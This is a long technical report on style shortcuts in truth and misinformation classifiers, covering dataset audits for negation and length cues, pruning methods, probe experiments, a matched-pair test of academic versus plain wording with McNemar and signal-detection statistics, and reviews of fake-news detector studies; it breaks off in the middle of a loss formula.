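Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Leaving out the negation count lowered the AUC to 0.641, the largest fall for any single feature. Leaving out the other negation feature, whether the answer opens with a negation, barely changed the AUC, but openings may still be informative because the count registers most of them. Leaving out both features lowered the AUC to 0.592, so it's worth removing whole groups of features as well as single ones.

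Negation is associated with false claims in FEVER, where people negated statements to make them false, but with true answers in TruthfulQA, where the right response to a myth is often "no". A classifier that learned this cue from one dataset would do badly on the other, so any list of "truthful" or "deceptive" wording needs to be checked on new data before it is reused.

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, with an AUC of 0.973. It pairs correct answers with false ones made up by a language model. The false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the AUC drops to 0.544 without the length-related features. Another benchmark, HaluBench, includes 10,000 examples copied from HaluEval QA, so it has the same flaw. MedHallu, which pairs the conclusions of real biomedical papers with false answers from a language model, comes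 next with an AUC of 0.821. Word count alone gives only 0.710, so the two kinds of answer also differ in other ways. FEVER has an AUC of only 0.578.

The audit reports AUC as well as accuracy, which matters because accuracy can be high simply when one label is more common. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, three quarters of the answers are false, so always answering "false" would be 75% accurate. The six features also reached 75% accuracy, but their AUC was only 0.542, where 0.5 is chance.

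An earlier attempt to detect truth from style had the same problem. In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) computed 220 linguistic features of GPT-3's answers to TruthfulQA and trained a classifier that reached 75.6% accuracy. But 642 of the 836 answers were untruthful, so labelling every answer untruthful would have scored 76.8%. When they trained on TruthfulQA and tested on OpenBookQA, or the reverse, accuracy fell to about 25%. A drop like this could occur if the classifier had mostly learned the more common label and the other dataset had the opposite majority, and Lee and colleagues report that theirs often favoured one label. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that truthful answers have a distinct style.

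### Removing the pairs that give the answer away

Once an audit has found a cue, there are several ways to deal with it. Researchers can rewrite the texts or give some of them more weight in training. Namjoo and colleagues remove pairs instead, so that they don't have to check the truth of any new text. Their method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score:

b = Σ |β| × |Δ|, summed over the features where the pair leans the same way as the whole dataset

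Here β is the weight that the audit's logistic regression gives a feature, and Δ is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. In an invented example, the negation count has a weight of 0.8 and the word count a weight of 0.1, and true answers tend to be higher on both. In one pair, the true answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation count and 0.5 lower on word count. The pair's score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The word count adds nothing because the true answer has fewer words than the false one, contrary to the trend.

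The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates all the scores and repeats until the AUC is at or below a chosen threshold. Then it goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the threshold. Refitting is essential, because when the researchers scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never got below 0.583.

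With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 it had removed and then restored. The resulting set, TruthfulQA-476, has an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 0.522. The permutation test gives p = 0.048, so the remaining signal is barely detectable. However, the algorithm ran until the AUC was low enough, so an independent check could give a higher value. The cleaned set ranks 14 language models in much the same order as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and about 8% of them fell below 0.915.

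The usual alternative is AFLite, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019). It needs no list of cues. In each round, it trains many simple classifiers on embeddings of random portions of the data and uses them to predict the labels of the rest. An item's predictability is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable items and repeats the process on those that remain.

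*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied adversarial filtering to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. Filtering left 182,000 of 550,000 training examples and cut a model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. A model trained on the filtered data did better on some tests where common shortcuts fail. On one, it scored 46%, compared with 28% for a model trained on all the data and 20% for one trained on a random subset of the same size.

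On TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues adapted AFLite to remove whole pairs and stopped it at 476 pairs. The six features still separated the remaining answers with an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune and 0.715 for random removal. The difference is real, but the comparison favours Audit-Prune because it works by minimising this AUC. AFLite could have removed cues that the six features don't cover. It could also have removed pairs because the facts were well known rather than because of their style, since embeddings carry some knowledge. Audit-Prune seems better when the relevant cues are known and the user wants to see what the algorithm is doing. AFLite is more useful when the cues are unknown and the dataset is large enough to lose two thirds of its items.

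### Do classifiers pick up these cues?

As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes, a successful baseline of this kind shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. To check whether they do, researchers usually test models on new examples where the cue favours the wrong answer. Namjoo and colleagues made 131 such pairs about common misconceptions. In each pair, the false answer opens with a negation, contains a hedge and has 13–18 words, while the true answer is a plain statement of 7–10 words. Their instructions to the language model that wrote the pairs include the knuckle myth, with "Knuckle cracking creates harmless gas bubbles in joint fluid" as the true answer and "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without consequence to your joints" as the false one.

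The researchers also made 131 pairs of ordinary factual answers, with instructions to ignore style. They then trained probes on nine language and embedding models, using either all of TruthfulQA or the 476 cleaned pairs. The table shows how often each probe picked the true answer (chance is 0.5). The last row shows the same figure for the six-feature classifier.

| Model | Inverted cues, full training set | Inverted cues, cleaned | Ordinary answers, full | Ordinary answers, cleaned |
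|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| BGE-large | 0.344 | 0.458 | 0.649 | 0.603 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.473 | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.634 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.618 | 0.733 | 0.534 | 0.481 |
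| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 0.634 | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Six features only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |

After training on the full set, five of the nine probes did worse than chance on the inverted pairs. But with only 131 pairs, a probe that guessed at random could easily score between about 0.41 and 0.59, so only Llama-3.2-3B and BGE-large were clearly worse than guessing. Training on the cleaned set significantly improved both, as well as SmolLM2-1.7B, Phi-3.5-mini and ModernBERT-base. The gain can't be due to the smaller training set, because Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.242 after training on random subsets of 476 pairs.

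The other four models barely changed. Namjoo and colleagues say that such models typically did well already, which is roughly true of three of them, but Qwen2.5-0.5B was near chance both before and after cleaning. Cleaning removed most of the reliance on style in Llama-3.2-3B and BGE-large, but they also ended up no better than chance at recognising truth.

The results for the ordinary answers look more encouraging, but they are little evidence that the probes detect truth. Most probes scored above 0.6, and cleaning made no significant difference to any of them. But the six-feature classifier, which has no factual knowledge, scored 0.679 after training on the cleaned set, higher than any of the nine probes trained on the same pairs. Even answers that a model wrote without any deliberate style apparently contain enough style cues to produce such scores.

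The inverted pairs also have problems. A language model compared 111 of the restyled false answers in the test with plain versions of the same claims, and flagged 40 as having changed the meaning. The researchers kept those 40 because they had checked against sources that each answer was still true or false as labelled, but this means the answers aren't always pure rewordings. Some are also convoluted, like the double negation in the knuckle example, and a probe could misread them without relying on any shortcut. Convoluted wording can't explain all the errors, though, because the same sentences caused fewer errors after training on cleaned data.

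### Adding features for academic register

The six features suit TruthfulQA, but they would miss much of what makes text sound academic. The matched pair about knuckles from the beginning of this report is a good test of this. The plain version is "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you get arthritis in your hands", and the academic one is "Habitual cracking of the metacarpophalangeal joints results in the development of arthritis of the hand". The first six rows of this table are the audit's features, and the others are possible additions.

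| Feature | Plain | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation | no | no |
| Negations | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges | 0 | 0 |
| Words | 13 | 15 |
| Average word length, in letters | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Type–token ratio | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Formality score | 50 | 93 |
| Specialist terms | 0 | 1 |
| Acronyms | 0 | 0 |
| Citation markers | 0 | 0 |
| Passive verbs | 0 | 0 |

Among the original six, only average word length clearly separates the two sentences. The formality score does much better. It is a measure by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele that needs only a program to tag the parts of speech:

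F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is a percentage of the words in the text. The academic sentence has 15 words: 5 nouns, 2 adjectives, 4 prepositions, 3 articles and 1 verb. Subtracting the verb from the other 14 words gives 13/15, or about 87%, so F is about 93. The plain sentence scores 50 if "your" counts as a pronoun and "lot" as a noun. Scores for single sentences vary a lot, so the measure works better on longer texts.

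The other additions are easy to define. Jargon density can be the share of words that don't appear in a list of the few thousand most common ones, and acronym density the share of words written entirely in capitals. Citation markers include "et al.", years in brackets, numbered references, and phrases such as "according to", "study shows" and "peer-reviewed". Namjoo and colleagues included these phrases in an earlier list of ten features, which they used to write the inverted pairs, but not in the six that they audit with. Counting passives takes a grammatical parser, which could also measure long noun phrases, since Biber and Gray found these more distinctive of academic prose than passives.

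An even easier option is to delete everything except stop words, the very common words like "the" and "of". Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* that models could predict a text's class significantly better than chance from its stop words alone. They studied text classification in general, not truth. But academic prose uses "of" often and "you" rarely, so the method should detect its style without a list of jargon. The stop words must exclude "not" and "no" if the aim is to keep register separate from negation.

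In unpaired data, jargon density can predict the labels even if every text has the same register, for example when the true texts are about medicine and the false ones about celebrities. Running the audit separately for each topic helps to separate the effect of topic from that of register. A high AUC is easier to interpret when topics are matched, as in MedHallu. MedHallu is also a good dataset for trying the longer list, since only its true answers come from research papers.

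The software that Lee and colleagues used can compute 220 features, but Namjoo and colleagues warn that a large set could make Audit-Prune overfit and remove pairs because of accidental patterns. It seems best to write down ten or fifteen features before looking at the labels, and to drop all the register features at the end to see what they contribute as a group.

### Why a low AUC isn't a certificate

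An audit can only find cues that its features measure. On FEVER, the six features classify 55% of the supported and refuted claims correctly, while *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports 79% for RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, trained on the claims alone. Some of this gap may come from RoBERTa's knowledge. But the audit also misses some of FEVER's strongest cues, such as "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to", because they aren't in its list of negations.

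The choice of classifier also matters. The answers to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, were so predictable from the options alone that other researchers released a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag. Models prompted with only the options did worse on it, as intended. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. They point out that any single classifier gives only a lower bound on how separable the right and wrong answers are. It is therefore worth running both the simple audit and a language model fine-tuned on the claims alone. If both do badly, the wording probably contains few cues to the label. If only the language model does well, the simple audit may lack a relevant feature, or the language model may be using factual knowledge.

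Checking only part of the input can miss some cues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) planted a code word in each of the two sentences that make up an SNLI example. Only the combination of the two words identified the label, so a model with both sentences could get every label right without understanding them, while a baseline with only one could do no better than chance. Similarly, if false answers in truth data tended to repeat more of the question's wording, an audit of the answers alone would miss that cue. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) also warns that near-chance results on part of the input don't guarantee that the data is free of cues.

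A *high* AUC can also mislead, because a cue may come from the subject matter. The right answer to "What happens if you swallow watermelon seeds?" is close to "nothing", so a true answer will tend to contain a negation. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't let negation reveal so much about which answers are true. That seems right, but negation may be legitimate evidence for a classifier that will only ever judge popular myths, just as a writing style is when text in that style has usually been true.

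Removing such a cue also changes the dataset's mix of topics. Audit-Prune kept all 9 of TruthfulQA's "subjective" pairs and 14 of the 16 on misquotations, but only 3 of the 16 on nutrition, 3 of the 9 on science and 1 of the 10 on politics. Anyone testing a classifier on nutrition myths would have only 3 pairs left, and would do better to keep the full set and report results separately for true answers with and without a negation.

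## Testing whether academic wording changes the verdict

The most direct way to check whether a classifier relies on style is to give it the same claims in plain and academic wording and compare its verdicts. This doesn't require access to the training data, so it works for trained detectors, prompted language models and probes.

### The matched-pair test, step by step

1. Collect true and false claims on the same subjects, all with settled answers, and note a reference for each. Leave out anything that experts still dispute.
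2. Write each claim in both registers. Take some originals from plain texts and some from academic ones. Otherwise every academic version will be a rewrite and every plain version an original.
3. Show raters both versions in random order, without telling them which came first, and ask whether one could be true while the other is false. Have other raters, who see only one version of each claim, look up whether it is true. Repair or drop the pairs that fail before anyone sees the classifier's verdicts.
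4. Fix the prompt, the cut-off between "true" and "false", and the planned analysis.
5. Submit the versions one at a time in random order. With a language model, start a new conversation for each, so that one answer can't influence the next.
6. Record the probability as well as the verdict, if the classifier gives one.
7. Compare the two versions of each claim, keeping true and false claims separate.

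Submitting one version at a time can show whether the classifier becomes more likely to accept both true and false claims. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, contrast this design with forced choice, where a participant sees two items together and has to say which is which. A participant who must call one item true and the other false can't show a general tendency to accept items as true.

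Step 6 needs extra care with language models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models for several kinds of judgment, including whether statements were true, and found that their answers often depended on which option the prompt named first. He therefore used both orders and averaged the log-odds. He also left a model out of his main comparisons if it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below 30%, since we learn little from a choice between two unlikely words.

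Academic wording may raise the probability that a model assigns to a false claim without changing the verdict, because the probability stays below the cut-off. The average change in log-odds within pairs is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of changed verdicts.

Matched pairs change the style and keep the truth value. Contrast sets do the opposite. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts make small edits to test items that usually change the correct label and leave the rest of the wording alone, including any cues in it. The two methods combine well:

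| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | If you go without vitamin C for months, you get scurvy. | If you go without vitamin C for months, you get rickets. |
| Academic | Prolonged dietary deficiency of ascorbic acid results in the development of scurvy. | Prolonged dietary deficiency of ascorbic acid results in the development of rickets. |

Gardner and colleagues score a model by its consistency, the share of sets where it gets every item right. A classifier that judges only by style gets two of these four sentences right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. Random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen.

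Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because the contrast set would then reflect that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the right rule, because nobody can write every variation. Matched pairs have the same limit, so a classifier that passes on medical myths might still fail on economics.

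### A constructed example

In this invented example, a classifier judges 100 false claims, each written once in plain wording and once in academic wording. It accepts 12 of the plain versions and 30 of the academic versions.

| False claims | Academic: "true" | Academic: "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "true" | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Plain: "false" | 22 | 66 | 88 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

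The false acceptance rate rises from 12% to 30%. The flip rate, the share of claims whose verdict changes, is 26%. Most of the flips go from "false" to "true", but it's important to report both directions because they can cancel out. In one real style swap, three of a model's verdicts flipped each way and its average didn't change.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean further in one direction than chance would explain. If the register made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 26 tosses is

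(1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600 + 14,950) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00027

Doubling this to allow for a lean in either direction gives p ≈ 0.0005. The 74 claims with unchanged verdicts don't affect the calculation. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) uses the same exact test to compare ways of prompting a model, and also reports an odds ratio with half a flip added to each side. For the flips counted here, that ratio is 22.5/4.5, so a flip towards "true" is about five times as likely as one towards "false".

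Statisticians disagree about which version of the test to use. Düvel and Kopiez prefer the exact one. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider it too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. Across 9,595 scenarios, the mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5%, and it needed fewer pairs than the exact test. In the example, mid-p gives p ≈ 0.0003, so the choice hardly matters. It can matter a lot when there are few flips. In a study of 21 children that they re-analyse, the flips split 7 to 1, and the exact test gives p = 0.070 while mid-p gives 0.039. It seems best to choose one version in advance, and mid-p is a good default.

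The classifier also judges 100 true claims. It accepts 80 in plain wording and 92 in academic wording, with 14 verdicts changing to "true" and 2 to "false". Its accuracy over all 200 claims falls only from 84% in plain wording to 81% in academic wording, because the additional true claims it accepts offset most of its additional errors on false claims. Someone who looked only at accuracy would probably ignore this small drop, although the classifier accepts two and a half times as many false claims in academic wording.

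The accuracy figures hide the effect of academic wording only because half of the claims are true. If nine in ten were false, as they might be for a filter that receives mostly suspicious posts, the same acceptance rates would give 87% accuracy for plain wording and 72% for academic wording.

### Has the classifier become worse or more lenient?

False acceptances can rise because the classifier has become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or because it has become more likely to label any claim true. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates these two causes. It assumes that the classifier gives each claim a score and labels the claim true if the score is above a cut-off. It also assumes that the scores of true and false claims form two bell curves of equal width.

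Let H be the share of true claims that the classifier accepts, and F the false acceptance rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means a strict classifier and a negative c a lenient one.

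For plain wording, z(0.80) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.12) ≈ −1.17. For academic wording, z(0.92) ≈ 1.41 and z(0.30) ≈ −0.52.

| | Plain | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 92% |
| False claims accepted | 12% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 81% |
| d′ | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| c | 0.17 | −0.44 |

The classifier can tell true claims from false ones almost as well as before, but it now accepts both much more readily. If it had accepted only 65% of the true claims in academic wording, with the false acceptance rate still at 30%, d′ would have fallen to 0.91 and c would have stayed near zero. That would suggest that the wording had made the classifier worse at telling true claims from false ones.

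In the example, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in c runs from −0.85 to −0.36, so the shift towards leniency is clear. The interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.58 to 0.41, so 100 claims of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate loss of discrimination.

A classifier's leniency toward academic wording also causes ranking errors when plain and academic claims are mixed. In the bell-curve model, academic wording raises the scores of true and false claims by similar amounts. The classifier then scores a true claim above a false one 92% of the time if both are plain and 91% of the time if both are academic, but only 83% of the time if the true claim is plain and the false one is academic. The last comparison is the relevant one for someone ranking forum posts and fake abstracts in one list.

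Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the usual correction adds half a claim to each count of acceptances and one claim to each total. If the two curves have different widths, moving the cut-off alone can change d′. Laubrock avoids this by calculating d′ from the AUC of the log-odds, as √2 × z(AUC), which doesn't depend on the cut-off. A negative value means that the classifier scores false claims above true ones, which leniency can't cause.

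The criterion also depends as much on the prompt as on the model, so a test should use the same prompt and settings for both registers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the criterion. In 168,000 trials with three models, it shifted sensitivity as well.

### When the rewrite changes the claim

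The test fails if the academic version makes a different claim. A hedge is the most common culprit, but there are others:

| Original | Rewrite | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. (false) | Habitual knuckle cracking may contribute to arthritis in susceptible individuals. | It claims only a possibility, which is hard to refute. |
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. (false) | Arthritis develops in a subset of habitual knuckle crackers. | It is true, because some of them would get arthritis anyway. |
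| Smoking raises your risk of lung cancer. (true) | Tobacco smoking elevates lung cancer risk by 23%. | The figure is far too low, so a true claim has become false. |

A classifier that accepts either of the first two rewrites may be judging it correctly, so a few careless rewrites can account for much of an apparent style effect. Suppose 10 of the 22 flips to "true" in the constructed example came from rewrites like these. Without those 10 claims, the flips split 12 to 4, and the exact p-value rises from 0.0005 to 0.08. The mid-p value is 0.049, which is a good reason to choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

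In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) had a language model rewrite 50 genuine celebrity stories in the style of hard news to see whether other models would then find them more believable. Lai checked ten rewrites by hand and found that one had simplified the content, which is a realistic rate of bad rewrites. The rewrites were also about 40% shorter than the originals (139 words instead of 231) and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. Lai presents the test as a diagnostic, not as a measure of the effect of style alone, which seems right.

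Automatic similarity scores can't replace human raters in checking whether a rewrite keeps the original claim. Adding "may" changes a claim while leaving almost every word in place, and a faithful academic rewrite may share few words with the original. Even the knuckle pair used earlier isn't an exact match, since "metacarpophalangeal joints" covers only the knuckles at the base of the fingers, but it should still pass because the narrower claim is just as false.

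### Controls

Even a faithful rewrite changes more than the register. Each of these controls rules out a different explanation for the flips:

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The same text submitted again | The verdict is unstable, and the flips are noise. |
| A paraphrase in the same register | The classifier reacts to any rewording. |
| Versions of matched length | The classifier reacts to length. |
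| Rewrites by people and by several language models | The classifier reacts to one writer's habits, or to machine-written text. |
| A named source with plain wording | The classifier trusts the source, not the style. |
| Academic wording with no source, or with an unreliable one | The style works only because it suggests a good source. |
| Jargon, hedges, figures and citations added one at a time | One ingredient causes an effect that seems to come from the whole register. |

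Resubmitting the same text takes little effort and can show how unstable a model's verdicts are. When Lai reran 249 genuine stories that DeepSeek-V3.2 had called fake, 94 got a different verdict, although the temperature was zero. This overstates the usual instability, because Lai had selected stories that the model got wrong, and borderline cases are common among those. Still, a researcher can't interpret a flip rate of 26% without knowing how many verdicts flip when the text is unchanged. Random instability should produce flips in both directions, however, so it can't easily explain a split of 22 to 4.

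Language models also tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a neat way to cancel such side effects when they measured what reward models respond to. They have a language model rewrite the text and then rewrite the result back, and they compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. For academic style, the effect on one claim would be

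score(academic rewrite) − score(plain rewrite of the academic rewrite)

One of their examples tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel changed its score, which it should not. The original review began with a vowel, was full of typos, and scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed the opening vowel but also fixed the typos, and it scored −5.6. Comparing these two would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the corrected spelling, and also scored −5.6. Across many reviews, as the researchers added more typos to those that began with a vowel, comparing the original with a single rewrite became increasingly misleading, while comparing the two rewrites still gave an effect near zero.

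The method relies on side effects being the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for academic style. A model may add a hedge when it rewrites a claim in academic style and remove it when it rewrites the claim back, and the method then counts the hedge as part of the style. Reber and colleagues also assume that side effects add to the score and don't interact with the attribute. If the first rewrite changes the claim's truth value, the second may not restore it, so raters still have to check both versions.

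Measuring the effect of each element of academic style separately requires a larger experiment. If jargon, hedges, figures and citations can each be present or absent, every claim has 16 versions, and the effect of jargon is the average difference in the classifier's output between the eight versions with it and the eight without. Jargon is the easiest to vary without changing the claim. For hedges, it helps to use claims that stay false when "may" is added, such as "the human heart may have six chambers." Figures and citations add claims of their own, so the researcher has to decide whether the classifier's inputs in actual use will include false claims with correct figures or with real but irrelevant citations.

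To separate the effect of academic wording from the effect of naming a source, the test needs a two-by-two design, with academic and plain versions of each text, both with and without a named source. Lai cites work by Germani and Spitale (2025) in which naming a different source systematically changed language models' judgments.

A prompt to a language model can also state that exactly half of the claims in each style are true. Style then carries no information about truth, so the usual reliability of academic writing can't justify any remaining preference for academic claims. But models don't always use such information correctly. When Laubrock told models what share of the texts an AI had written, models without post-training adjusted their log-odds too little, and most post-trained models adjusted theirs too much.

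### How many claims the test needs

The number of pairs needed depends on how many verdicts flip as well as on the size of the effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses an approximation for the smallest difference that McNemar's test will detect 80% of the time at the 5% level:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √(share of pairs that flip / number of pairs)

In the constructed example this is 2.80 × √(0.26/100), or about 14 percentage points. The observed rise of 18 points is above that. Rearranging the formula gives the number of false claims needed:

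| Rise in false acceptance rate | 10% of verdicts flip | 20% flip | 30% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 314 | 628 | 942 |
| 10 points | 79 | 157 | 236 |
| 15 points | impossible | 70 | 105 |

These numbers don't include true claims, which have to be added. The approximation is rough when there are few flips, so it is better then to count the flips directly. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, calculates that 20 flips are enough only if they split at least 80% to 20%. A split of 75% to 25% takes about 30 flips.

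The flip rate isn't known in advance, but researchers can estimate it with a pilot. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a procedure from clinical trials for revising the sample size partway through without re-estimating the effect. In a style test, researchers could count the flips without looking at their direction, so they wouldn't be tempted to stop as soon as the result looked good.

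Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), 65% of people really prefer one system, but a survey of 25 people gives a significant result only about 30% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to flips. With 25 flips, a split must be at least 18 to 7 to be significant, so a true lean of 65% reaches significance only when the sample shows 72% or more. For complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulating the whole experiment many times with plausible numbers and counting how often the result is significant.

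Many sample-size calculators assume two separate groups, so they can give the wrong number for paired data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows that a common way of adapting their output to paired data gives about half the required number. Distinguishing 65% from 60% with a moderate correlation within pairs requires 1,028 pairs, but this method gives 515.

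Several rewrites of one claim don't count as several claims. A classifier that has learned that vitamin C has nothing to do with rickets will probably reject every version of a claim linking them. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole claims with all their versions, or whole sets like the scurvy grid. Results for claims on the same subject may also be correlated. When Kotawala allowed for this on a benchmark with 14 subjects, the number of neighbouring model pairs that the benchmark couldn't reliably rank rose from four of nine to six.

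Testing each ingredient of style separately requires even more examples, because each added comparison is another chance of a false alarm. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models don't mention, uses a significance threshold of roughly 0.001 for this reason. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, it can detect differences of about 4 to 5 points, and the effects it reports average 3.4. A change in d′ is even harder to detect. With 100 true and 100 false claims like those in the constructed example, only a change of about 0.7 would show up reliably, and detecting a change half that size would take 400 of each.

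## What the tests show for trained misinformation detectors

The best-known tests of trained detectors use whole news articles instead of matched pairs of single claims, and most compare the styles of newspapers, tabloids and partisan websites. These tests are good evidence that detectors can learn style instead of truth, but weaker evidence about whether academic wording affects them.

### Style reveals the publisher better than the truth

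The hope of detecting falsehood from style comes partly from forensic psychology, where the Undeutsch hypothesis holds that accounts of real memories differ in content and quality from invented ones. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) tested whether style also reveals false news, using 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked. The articles came from three mainstream publishers and six that the researchers call "hyperpartisan", meaning extremely one-sided, with three on the far left and three on the far right. Their classifier used features such as stop words, parts of speech and readability scores, and they always tested it on publishers that were not in its training data.

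The classifier could tell hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged articles that deserve the flag, with recall (R), the share of deserving articles that get one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P was 0.69 and R was 0.89. Flagging every article would have scored 0.66.

For fake news, the best F1 was only 0.46, while flagging every article as fake would have scored 0.56. Potthast and colleagues ran this test only on the hyperpartisan publishers, and counted an article as fake if the journalists had rated it mostly false or a mixture of true and false. Excluding articles without factual content, 291 of the 749 hyperpartisan articles were fake (39%), compared with 8 of the 814 mainstream ones (1%). A detector trained on all nine publishers could therefore appear to detect fake news when it had only learned to recognise partisan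 writing.

Language models pose a different problem because the same model can write true and false sentences in the same style. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had Grover, a language model trained on news, add answers to questions about CNN articles. Human annotators labeled the answers true or false. A detector built on Grover was highly accurate at detecting a single machine-written sentence in an article, but only 71% accurate at separating true answers from false ones. That is still well above chance, since the reported precision and recall imply that about half the answers were false. Some of this accuracy could come from facts that Grover had learned.

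In a second experiment, Schuster and colleagues made *New York Times* articles false by adding and deleting negations, which hardly changes the style. The detector's accuracy was 53% with two changes per article and 65% with ten.

Lying may not leave reliable traces in writing either. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write persuasive texts about statements such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", and to report their own beliefs. A text counted as deceptive if it contradicted its author's belief, whether or not the statement was true. In two German collections and one English one, the cues that earlier research had linked to lying, such as hedges and fewer first-person pronouns, barely correlated with deception. Classifiers that did well on older datasets scored close to chance on these texts. Some cues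 correlated weakly with deception in the older datasets, but these cues differed between datasets, which suggests that the correlations came from how each dataset was collected.

People can say false things without lying, as when someone who believes the knuckle-cracking myth repeats it. This makes the result more discouraging for style-based detectors, because if deliberate lies leave no consistent trace in the wording, there is little reason to expect sincere mistakes to leave one.

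### Rewriting news in the style of another outlet

Language models have made it easy to change an article's style without changing its content. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They tested 13 detectors on the rewritten articles, which came from three datasets: PolitiFact (politics), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN, whose unreliable articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

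The largest fall in F1 for a trained detector was 32 percentage points, from 84 to 52, on LUN. On GossipCop, no trained detector lost more than 6 points. The paper's abstract reports a fall of up to 38%, but that figure is for Llama 2, a language model that the researchers prompted without training it for the task. Its F1 fell 38 percentage points, from 71 to 33, also on LUN.

These losses don't measure how often detectors accept fake news in a reputable style, because the real articles changed style too. Wu and colleagues also tested other outlets, which helps separate the two effects. On LUN, the score of a detector based on RoBERTa fell from 82.1 to 52.5 when real articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and fake ones imitated CNN. Replacing only the *National Enquirer* with *The Sun* raised the score to 68.3, while replacing only CNN with *The New York Times* raised it to 53.6. So over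 half of the loss depended on which tabloid the real articles imitated. The detector seems to have made many of its errors by rejecting true stories that sounded like a tabloid.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is a detector named SheepDog. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a reliable style ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and one in an unreliable style ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). Training then minimises the sum of three losses:

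L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

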